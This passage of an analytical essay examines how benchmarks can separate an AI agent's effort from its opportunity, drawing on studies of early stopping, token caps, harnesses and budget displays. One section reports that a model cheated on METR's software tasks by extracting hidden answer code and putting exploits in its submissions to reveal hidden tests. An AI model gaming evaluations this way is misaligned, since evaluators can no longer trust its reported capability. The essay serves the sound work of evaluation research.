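SkillHorizon runs that went through at least one compaction completed 71 per cent of their goals on average, compared with 37 per cent for runs that did not, and made about four times as many tool calls. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show a benefit from compaction, because an agent that stops early never reaches it. Losing text does lead to more errors, but that doesn't show that the agents quit. When a summary had removed an earlier result that an agent needed, its work passed the first check 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent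 when the result was still in view.

A model might still become more likely to stop as the text gets longer, well before the context window is full. None of these benchmarks can show whether this happens, because in all of them the text grows as the agent works.

### Habits of conversation

Developers train chat models on exchanges in which the model does some work and then waits for a person to reply. Stopping too soon does little harm there, because the person can write "go on". In a benchmark nobody replies, so stopping too soon ends the run with the work unfinished.

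Liu and colleagues told agents that a final answer "is not a progress update". Agents that submitted one were prompted to confirm it and told that they could not act afterwards. In the run with 81 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol received this prompt and submitted its final answer again without using another tool. Confusing a final answer with a progress report is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the instructions also let agents end a task "whether complete or incomplete" if they said what remained, so the model broke no rule by stopping. A learned habit of reporting back after a moderate amount of work would produce this behaviour.

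If early stopping came from such a habit, each model would tend to stop after its own typical amount of work, however long the task. The differences between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Inkling fit this loosely. The verified routes can't rule it out, because the median route takes 16 operations and Gemini stopped after 46 steps on average, so a model with a habit of stopping there would usually have finished the task first. But these researchers compared finished models, not ways of training them, so the role of training remains a plausible guess.

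### Stops caused by the harness

Agents often write short remarks between tool calls, such as "I've found the bug and will fix it next." A harness that ends the run at any message without a tool call would stop there, before the fix. In the record of the run, the agent would appear to have quit, although it had said in its last message that it would continue. OpenAI's API has a field called "phase" that marks a message as interim commentary or as the final answer, and without it, interim remarks can be mistaken for final answers.

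Outright breakdowns are a smaller problem in these benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute about 3 per cent of failures to harness errors. Vasudevan and colleagues repeated any run in which their own software failed to interpret a request, so their counts exclude such failures.

A harness can also affect how well a model finishes. Liu and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of their finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same reasoning setting and allowances.

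| Harness | Succeeded | Submitted a failed final answer | Used up the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 9 | 38 | 3 |
| Codex | 42 | 8 | 0 |

Success rose from 18 to 84 per cent when the same model ran in Codex instead of the benchmark's own harness. In the benchmark's harness, the model had to write each action as a block of structured text, while in Codex it called the business tools directly. The route to the model and the handling of long text also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

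The result is also weaker evidence about quitting than it seems. Across all the finance tasks in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied about 90 per cent of the separate goals but still failed most tasks as a whole, so Codex probably helped it mostly to complete work that was nearly done. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the document tasks in Codex, so we don't know whether the model would have published the other 70 pages there. Even so, a claim that a model stops early should name the harness as well as the model.

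### Carrying on after the work is done

Agents also make the opposite mistake. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied five models that fixed reported problems in real software projects. They saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version. If the code first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, the lag is S − F, and the share of the run that came after the fix is

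(S − F) / S

An agent that has a correct fix at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5 per cent of its run.

In successful runs, the median share was 35 to 37 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, depending on the benchmark, and 54 to 60 per cent for Laguna-XS.2. It was 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, although their lags were only ten and six steps. Qwen3-Coder's share was nearly the same, 37 per cent, in a different harness. In the settings where Cim and colleagues sorted the extra steps by type, agents spent 48 to 63 per cent of them on checks, such as running tests, and another 15 to 29 per cent on reading more of the code. Most runs that reached a correct fix kept it, but in 1 to 8 per cent of them the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

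Only someone who has the answers can find this stopping point, as with Caldarella and colleagues' first correct steps. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8 per cent of a set of 500 Python tasks. Its first edit to the code was already correct in 82 per cent of the runs that ever reached a correct fix, but that is only about 36 per cent of all runs, so it would be unwise for the agent to submit its first edit unchecked.

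Some of the steps after a fix are checks that a careful worker would do, and others repeat checks that have already passed. The lag doesn't separate the two, so a long lag shows that the agent persisted, but not that persisting was useful.

Agents may also be more likely to stop late on software repairs than on long business tasks. A repair is usually one small change that an agent can test repeatedly, whereas publishing 81 pages takes new work on each page. An agent that checks its work thoroughly could therefore stop late on the repair and still stop early on the pages.

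### Which early stops show a lack of effort?

An early stop is good evidence of low effort if the agent ended the run itself, had room to continue, could see that work remained, and knew how to do the next part. If the harness ended the run, the stop is not evidence about the model's effort.

Timeouts fail this test because the agent was still working. It may have wasted its time, but that is a problem of skill or planning. Most of the near-complete runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench also fail the test, because the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

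The early finishes in BABA-Bench are harder to classify. The agents had actions and useful things left to do, but the verified-route experiment suggests that they often couldn't tell what those things were. An agent that claimed completion without confirming that the patient had received the walker skipped a demanding part of the task. It put little effort into that check, even if it worked hard on everything before it. An agent that said openly that work remained can be faulted only for giving up the search too soon. That criticism is partly fair to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which used less than a third of its actions in an average run, but it mostly doesn't apply to Inkling, which often searched until it reached the action cap.

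The 81-page run meets the conditions best. GPT-5.6 Sol had 90 per cent of its allowance left, had completed the same procedure 11 times, and confirmed its decision to stop when the harness prompted it. The instructions allowed it to stop, so it was not disobedient, but it still put in little effort, just as a worker who may go home whenever he likes does if he leaves after 11 pages out of 81.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures on the longest tasks are probably similar, though the evidence is weaker. Its median failed run on those tasks achieved almost nothing, which doesn't prove that the model knew how to proceed. But it completed 92 per cent of its goals on the shortest tasks, which were generated by the same rules. It may have been unable to organise a task with hundreds of parts, or it may have declined to start. Asking it to continue without new information would help distinguish these explanations,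 because an agent that had merely quit should then get further.

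## Can effort be told apart from opportunity?

An agent that quits with 90 per cent of its token allowance left plainly had room to do more. Most runs are harder to judge, because tokens measure both a model's opportunity and its effort. In a one-hour exam, the hour is a student's opportunity and what she does with it is her effort, and the hour passes whether or not she works. A language model, by contrast, uses up its allowance only by writing tokens, each of which takes about the same amount of computation. A run of 8,000 tokens may therefore reflect how much the model was inclined to do, how much the harness let it do, or both.

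Giving up is easier to observe in the model than in the student. When a model gives up, a tester can count the tokens it left unused, whereas the student's hour runs out whether or not she keeps working. But a model can also fill its token allowance by repeating itself, so using every token doesn't prove hard work.

### Where the model would have stopped

Let L be the number of tokens a model would write on a problem if nothing cut it off, and let B be the hard cap. The tester observes the smaller of the two:

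T = min(L, B)

T equals L if the model stopped by itself, but if the cap ended the run, the tester learns only that L is at least B. Statisticians call this censoring. It also occurs in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, since doctors know only that those patients lived at least that long.

Suppose three runs have a cap of 10,000 tokens. One ends on its own at 4,000 tokens, and the cap cuts off the other two at 10,000. The average recorded length is 8,000 tokens, but without the cap it could have been any figure from 8,000 upwards. One of the truncated runs might have needed 50 more tokens and the other 300,000 more. We therefore can't rank these two runs by effort, and an average that includes many truncated runs reflects the cap more than the model.

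L isn't a measure of effort either, since it also depends on the problem's difficulty and on the model's skill and wordiness. Still, a hidden cap changes the model's opportunity without changing its effort. Effort can affect the result only through what the model writes, including where it stops, and a hidden cap only cuts the text off. If nothing in the text so far mentions the cap, the model behaves the same way up to the cut, whether the cap is 10,000 tokens or 100,000.

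This lets a tester work out the effect of smaller hidden caps from long runs. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that act on 3D scenes, scored saved stages of its runs as if the limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150 steps. From the lowest limit to the highest, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the combination of model and settings, and the ranking of those combinations changed. Scores rose by 51.3 points on average in the "Camera" tasks but barely changed in the "Articulated" tasks. A ranking at any single limit therefore depends partly on which limit was chosen.

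The method works only if testers record what ended each run. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined the open model Olmo-3-7B after further training. Under one training method, 78.9 per cent of its responses to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K broke off before the reasoning was complete because the model wrote its end marker too soon. None of these responses had reached the token limit. Under another method, 41.8 per cent of responses to chemistry questions were incomplete, and nearly all of those had hit the limit. A tester who assumed that every unfinished response had run out of tokens would therefore misinterpret the GSM8K results.

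Many harnesses also impose several caps at once, and B is whichever the run reaches first. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) allows 1,024 tokens for each response and 128,000 for the whole run, caps tool calls and turns, and ends a run early once success is impossible. It justifies the 1,024-token cap by noting that 99 per cent of responses in successful runs used 476 tokens or fewer. But a response that reaches the cap ends the run, so successful runs can't include one, and their response lengths don't show how many tokens the truncated responses needed. *ToolBottleneckBench* acknowledges that the cap is tight for some models whose reasoning counts against it, and reports a separate test with caps up to sixteen times as large.

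### How a cap changes a score

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, used the same idea of a natural length L to explain why reasoning models can do badly under small caps. If F(B) is the share of problems on which L is no greater than B, accuracy is

accuracy at cap B = F(B) × a + (1 − F(B)) × t

where a is accuracy on the runs that finish and t is accuracy on the truncated ones. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on and a cap of 512 tokens, finished 37.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems and got 99.0 per cent of those right. It got 31.8 per cent of the truncated ones right, because the scoring software looked for an answer in the unfinished text. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9 per cent, which is the score they observed.

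With thinking off and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 per cent and used 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, it caught up only at a cap of 2,048. The cap could also reverse the ranking of models. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5 per cent with thinking off, slightly above Qwen3-8B, but only 18.4 per cent with thinking on, which was below Qwen3-8B. The larger model tended to reason at greater length, and only 0.7 per cent of its runs finished within 512 tokens. Someone who saw only the scores with thinking on might conclude that the larger model was less able or less diligent.

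The problems that the model finished within 512 tokens were probably the easier ones, so the 99.0 per cent figure doesn't show that the truncated runs would have been almost as accurate with more tokens. Raising the cap lets the model finish harder problems, so accuracy among finished runs can fall while the total score rises.

### Splitting up token efficiency

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply this kind of accounting to a common measure, the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens. They show that it equals

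1,000 × c × k / m

where c is the share of runs that finish before the cap, k is the share of finished runs that are correct, and m is the average number of tokens generated. The formula requires a run to finish in order to succeed. All three quantities are available even for models whose reasoning is hidden. Dividing one model's efficiency by another's gives the product of three ratios, one for each quantity, so the comparison shows where the difference comes from.

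Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles that require tracking several people through a series of conditional changes. Each run could use up to 32,768 tokens, including the question. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 76 and 75 per cent, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416, making o4-mini about 2.3 times as efficient. Gemini was usually right when it finished, and its largest source of lost accuracy was runs cut off at the token limit. Many other models finished their runs but often got the answer wrong, so the team calls them limited by logic.

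A response may also be long because the problem requires more work. To help separate wordiness from difficulty, Kaiser and colleagues divide the tokens by a measure of the work each problem requires, such as the number of conditions the solver must check. Models then differed about ninefold, from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per unit of work.

The split has no category for giving up. If a model stops after 200 tokens and submits a guess, the run counts as finished and wrong, and the failure looks like faulty logic. Because the run is short, it also raises the model's measured efficiency. To detect quitting, a tester has to check how much of the token allowance was left in the runs that finished with a wrong answer.

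### Two invented models

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, each attempt 100 tasks under a hidden cap of 10,000 tokens and solve 50. P's successful runs average 6,000 tokens. Q writes about 2,000 tokens on almost every task, whether it succeeds or fails.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50 | 50 |
| Failures at the cap | 45 | 2 |
| Failures after the model stopped by itself | 5 | 48 |
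| Average tokens | 7,900 | 2,160 |
| Share of runs finished | 55% | 98% |
| Share of finished runs correct | 91% | 51% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Both models score 50 per cent, but Q is nearly four times as efficient. On Kaiser and colleagues' account, P is limited by truncation and Q by logic. But Q's 48 failures could also come from stopping too soon, since it left about 80 per cent of its allowance unused each time.

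If the tester raises the hidden cap to 40,000 tokens, Q should solve 50 to 52 tasks, apart from chance variation, because only two of its runs reached the old cap. P could solve anywhere from 50 to 95. The original data can't narrow that range, because all they show about the 45 truncated runs is that they needed at least 10,000 tokens.

A higher effort setting under the original cap should have nearly the opposite effect. Q has room to write more, so it may solve more tasks if it had been stopping too soon. P has little room left. If the higher setting made P's successful runs two thirds longer, their average length would reach the cap, and P could fail tasks it had been solving.

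Either prediction may fail. If Q writes three times as much on high effort and still fails the same 48 tasks, it probably lacks the skill or knowledge. If P uses all 40,000 tokens and solves no more tasks, it was stuck rather than short of tokens. If Q's token count doesn't change, the setting didn't take effect, and the tester learns nothing about effort.

### Giving models more room

Raising a cap can improve results at first and then make little difference. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, allowed agents 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. From 5 to 10 calls, success rose and far fewer runs failed by exceeding the limit. From 10 to 15, neither figure changed much, so most remaining failures had other causes.

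An agent that reaches its token limit would not necessarily have done better with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one agent used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Another agent hit that limit on only 19 per cent of its failures. Doubling the first agent's limit to 5 million barely improved its success rate. That agent looks like P, but its long runs were mostly not on their way to a solution.

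*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of a token cap. The researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 136 short Python programs, each with a bug, and ran each one four times, for 544 runs per condition. The model submitted a complete program at each turn, and the harness reported how many hidden tests it had passed. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, including both what the model read and what it wrote, which was enough for roughly two attempts.

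Without the cap, 73.5 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 53.5 per cent under a cap that the model wasn't told about. Of the 544 capped runs, 253 failed, all at the cap. Removing the cap added about 109 successes, so having too few tokens explains about 43 per cent of those failures. Most of the runs that still failed continued to a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, 26 times the cap. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, all 108 capped runs reached the cap and none succeeded, but only 11.1 per cent succeeded without it.

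This design measures opportunity almost in isolation, because the model had hardly any way to quit. A run ended when a program passed, when it reached a limit, or when the model replied three times without code. Most agents can end their own runs, so their results could reflect either effort or opportunity. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap tools that work at scale. The harness cut off 21 of 60 runs at a budget of 5 million tokens, and the agents ended the other 39 themselves. One agent thought a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped.

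### Telling the model how much room it has

Telling a model its token budget can change what it does even when the hard cap stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a Claude model with a task budget sees a countdown of the tokens left for the whole job, but the budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They limited how many times an agent could search and how many times it could open a page. On 289 questions in Chinese, an ordinary agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30.7 per cent correctly at every limit from 30 upwards. On a similar set in English, it averaged about 14 searches per question, and fewer than one question in 100 reached a limit of 50. The agent usually stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough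 or that it was stuck. In the terms used above, L was well below B, so raising B made no difference.

Their own system tells the agent how much of its budget remains. Its accuracy on the Chinese questions rose from 29.8 per cent with a limit of 3 to 37.4 per cent with a limit of 200. The system also makes the agent keep a plan and check each proposed answer against the question, so the whole rise can't be credited to knowing the budget. In a separate comparison with 100 calls per tool, telling the agent its budget raised accuracy from 31.5 to 32.9 per cent, and adding planning and checking raised it to 39.1. Most of that gain therefore came from a harness that prompted the agent to do more of the demanding parts of the task.

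Knowing the budget mattered more when it was tight. Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 500 software repairs, limiting the number of commands it could run.

| Limit on commands | Solved without a budget display (%) | Solved with one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| 60 | 53.2 | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0 | 70.0 |

With a limit of 50 commands, the agent ran about 46 on average with or without the display, but it solved 50% more problems when it had the display. It must therefore have used its commands differently. Having the display helped slightly more than having ten extra commands.

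Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they included a placebo condition, in addition to one with no extra sentence and one that announced the cap. The placebo added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length as the announcement, saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No cap, nothing stated | 73.5 |
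| No cap, budget stated anyway | 76.5 |
| Cap, nothing stated | 53.5 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence added | 60.7 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9 |

Stating the budget improved results by 4.4 points over saying nothing, while the irrelevant sentence improved them by 7.2. The information about the budget therefore added nothing and may have done slight harm, though the difference of −2.8 points has a confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A countdown at every turn and three other wordings did no better. Nabi and colleagues tried only one irrelevant sentence, and its mention of evaluation may itself have affected the model.

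The 18.6-point gain on the software repairs is much larger than this placebo effect, but without a placebo in the same harness, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the budget. The results may disagree because the tasks differ. In Nabi and colleagues' harness, each turn is one complete attempt, so the model has nothing to plan even if it knows the budget. An agent repairing a large program has to divide its commands between reading the code and changing it, and it can leave too few for the changes.

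A stated budget can also encourage useless work. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a search tool return irrelevant passages and observed when agents stopped relying on it. When asked, the models called 97 to 100 per cent of these results useless, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer at that point on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

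Zhang and colleagues then told the models that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters typically answered on the eighth action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16, these models answered on the sixteenth, making about twice as many calls with no more success. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, answered only one step later, though it made 46 per cent more calls. In another condition, once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. The stopping point then stayed the same when the budget doubled.

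For the smaller models, the stated budget practically determined L. They used their full allowance each time, so a tester who measured the share used would see maximum effort. But the last eight searches went to a source that the models' own output described as useless, so those searches are better described as using up the budget than as effort.

### Do effort and opportunity differ in kind?

A sceptic could argue that effort and opportunity differ only by convention. The operator chooses the cap, the stated budget and the effort setting, and each changes how many tokens the model produces. Harding and Sharadin's definition implies that running a model on "low" is a background condition, like a smaller cap. On this view, "effort" is whichever part of the circumstances a tester chooses to attribute to the model.

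The sceptic is right that the effort setting is a circumstance, but it affects the output differently from a hidden cap. The cap leaves everything before the cut unchanged, while the setting is part of the text the model reads and can change the response from the first token. "Opportunity" fits a limit on what the model can produce, and "effort" fits how the model uses the freedom it has, even when somebody else asked for that level of work. Similarly, a manager who asks for a quick job affects how hard an employee works without reducing the time available. Anthropic also describes the setting as changing cost while keeping the model's core capabilities intact.

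In practice, a model may also write fewer reasoning tokens than it is allowed. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to an earlier control that set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, says that Claude may not use the whole allowance, especially above 32,000 tokens.

A stronger objection is that telling a model its budget changes how it plans, as well as how much it can do. Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, can make Claude refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. A person who saw that a job wouldn't fit might sensibly do the same. The model then does less because of what it believes about its opportunity. That belief can also be wrong. If an operator's software resends the full conversation and also subtracts past use from the budget it passes on, the countdown falls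 too fast and Claude wraps up sooner than it needs to. Claude's opportunity is unchanged, but its effort, in the sense of how much it did of the work it was free to do, has dropped because of an accounting error and not because it was less willing.

When a model paces itself by a stated budget, the length L at which it would stop by itself depends on the budget B. The model then has no single natural length, but a different one for each budget the tester announces. Effort can still be distinguished from opportunity as long as the tester specifies what the model was told.

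Limits during training may also affect when a model stops. Suppose a developer trains a model under a cap of 8,000 tokens and gives no reward for unfinished answers. The model may learn to finish within 8,000 tokens and continue to do so when a customer allows 64,000. Its low effort would then result from an earlier lack of opportunity. The altered Olmo model often ended its responses before completing its reasoning, which shows that training can change where a model stops. In that case, though, training seems to have damaged the form of the answer rather than taught the model to use tokens sparingly.

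The two explanations are still different despite this history, because they call for different remedies. Raising the cap won't help a model that stops at 8,000 out of habit, while a higher setting or a request to continue might. Similarly, a person who learned to leave at four in a previous job is still leaving early in this one. But the history weakens the case for blaming the model. It also makes measured effort harder to compare between models, because each one learned to stop under different conditions.

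Equal caps don't give equal opportunity either. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut models to 10 per cent of their usual tokens on AIME problems. A Grok model still got 83 per cent right, while models from OpenAI and DeepSeek got none right. The same proportional cut may remove only repetition from a wordy model's reasoning but remove the answer from a terse model's. A Gemini model got 17 per cent right with truncated reasoning and 67 per cent with no reasoning, so a small reasoning budget can be worse than none if the model can't fit its reasoning within it.

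Effort is therefore easiest to tell apart from opportunity when the cap is hidden from the model, the model can end its own run, and the record shows whether the model or the cap ended it. The two are harder to separate when the model knows its budget, when training has fitted it to an earlier limit, or when the harness decides what counts as stopping, because in each case the opportunity the model had influenced the work it did.

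### A crossed design

A tester can separate these influences by varying them independently on the same tasks. One version would test every combination of two effort settings (low and high), two hard caps (small and large), two harnesses and three prompts (containing an irrelevant sentence, a small stated budget or a large stated budget), for a total of 24 conditions. At 544 runs per condition, the size Nabi and colleagues used for their main comparison, the experiment would take 13,056 runs, a little over twice as many as their whole study.

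The harness would have to record what ended each run and let the agent end a run itself. The table gives the expected effect of each change when the tester holds everything else fixed.

| Change | Runs that the cap had ended | Runs that the model had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cap, not mentioned to the model | Continue, and some may succeed | Stay the same |
| Higher effort setting | Probably still reach the cap, perhaps with less of the task done | Get longer, and some may succeed or reach the cap |
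| Larger stated budget | May be further from finished, if the model plans for room it doesn't have | Get longer, if the model paces itself by the figure |
| Different harness | May end sooner or later, because actions use different amounts of the allowance | May end sooner or later, because the rules for finishing differ |

The top row tests whether the distinction works. If runs that the model ended itself get longer when only a hidden cap is raised, information about the cap is reaching the model, and the tester needs to find the source. Sampling makes runs vary, so the comparison needs many runs, or software that can reproduce a run exactly up to the cut.

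Some of the most useful conditions state a false budget. If the tester states a small budget but enforces a large one, a model that stops at the small figure is choosing to do less, although it has good reason to. If the tester states a large budget but enforces a small one, the model may pace itself for the large one and be cut off before it finishes. Comparing both conditions with the one that adds an irrelevant sentence separates the effect of the stated budget from the effect of adding any sentence.

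The effort setting and the cap should also interact. For a model like P, high effort might help only under the large cap. *CLASHarness* may have shown the small-cap half of this pattern, since Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse at high effort when it had only 20 steps. For a model like Q, high effort should help under both caps, and the larger cap should help little without high effort. If neither change helps, the tester can stop looking for a lack of effort or room on those tasks.

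Testers leave out the harness more often than any other factor, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the same finance tasks in Codex than in the benchmark's own harness. If a higher effort setting helps a lot in one harness and hardly at all in another, then the effort a setting produces depends on both the model and the harness, and a measurement from one harness can't be assumed to hold in others.

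## What does a failure at a given effort and budget show?

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only one favourable set of background conditions, so finding one is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it can't would mean ruling out every set, and nobody can test them all. A failure is therefore evidence of inability but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on which conditions the tester tried and what the model was doing in them.

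### The testing protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure. The tester fixes the task, writes many questions for it, and picks several sets of background conditions. For a reasoning model, these would include different effort settings, caps, prompts and harnesses. The tester runs every question in each set and uses a test chosen in advance to check whether each output was directed at the task. For each set, the tester discards the outputs that fail this check and calculates the model's success rate on the rest. If the model succeeded reliably in at least one set, the tester concludes that it has the ability. Otherwise, the tester concludes that it lacks the ability, though in practice this covers only the sets tried.

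Suppose a model faces 100 tasks under two prompts. Under the first it tries on 90 and solves 54 of them, or 60 per cent. Under the second it tries on only 20 and solves 18, or 90 per cent. Taken literally, the protocol ranks the second prompt higher, although the model solved a third as many tasks and may have tried only on the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence is better the more questions the model tries on. They advise caution when it tries on a narrow range, but don't say how narrow.

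### Hard work on the wrong task

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs with cheating.

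| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

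The success rate measures how often the model does the job properly if the cheating counts as failure, and how often it can get past the tests if the cheating counts as success. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard the runs, because the output is best explained as directed at passing the tests and not at writing the software. A tester could check this by planting a wrong answer in the hidden source code and seeing whether the model submits it. Finding and exploiting a loophole can take a lot of work, and a token count would include all of it as effort.

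Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. The remaining runs may also be biased. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look more able than it is. The bias is smaller if the model cheats whenever it notices a loophole. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR thinks the prompt and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so changing them is another way to get more usable runs.

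### One model in two harnesses

Even a model that tries at the right task may fail because of the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model at six effort levels in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

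| Effort level | Standard: score (%) | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, each step up in effort from low raised Astra's score by less than the one before: 21 points, then 16, then 4.5, then 3.4. From those scores alone, a tester might conclude that Astra was levelling off at around 65 per cent, but it scored 96.7 per cent in the other harness with no reasoning at all. The effort setting mattered a lot when the model had little memory, but hardly at all when it had plenty.

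OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. Its tests ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Measured by tokens, the model tried about six times as hard in the official harness, where it scored lower, but it spent much of that effort recovering discarded information.

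OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect with Astra. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because it can use the Standard one to compare models through the same minimal interface and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

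### One model and more money

A spending limit restricts opportunity more simply, by ending the attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, which ran until it succeeded or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's other 66 attempts all reached the spending limit, so they show only that it did not find a proof within $300.

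Adamczewski and Bloom then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different agent configurations. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Attempts that solved it | Cost of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost at least $300, so anyone who took the main results as the limit of Astra's ability would have been wrong about all three. One proof in three attempts is not reliable success, but a mathematician needs only one. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability depend on the ability, and note that a single success may be cause for concern when the ability is harmful.

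Of the remaining 63 problems, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and solved none. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a given problem on each attempt, three attempts would all fail 30 per cent of the time, so we can't conclude much about a single problem from three failures. But it can't have had such a chance on most of the 56, because 172 straight failures would then be practically impossible.

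An inaccurate budget display complicates the $300 result. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, about half the real ones. When Astra had really spent $300, the display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards, but they acknowledge that Astra paced itself by the displayed figure and might have behaved differently with the true one.

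A model could also find the right argument and run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those problems were evidently solvable, but another system's solution doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

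### How testers choose a budget

A tester who wants to follow progress over time can fix a modest cap for every model or raise the cap until raising it further no longer improves results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps each task at 2.5 million tokens in its main series of hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

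METR's original time-horizon study set token limits high enough for success rates to reach a plateau, and METR's current tests follow the same method, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a later note on metrics, METR (2026) points out that a plateau score isn't well defined if the score never stops rising.

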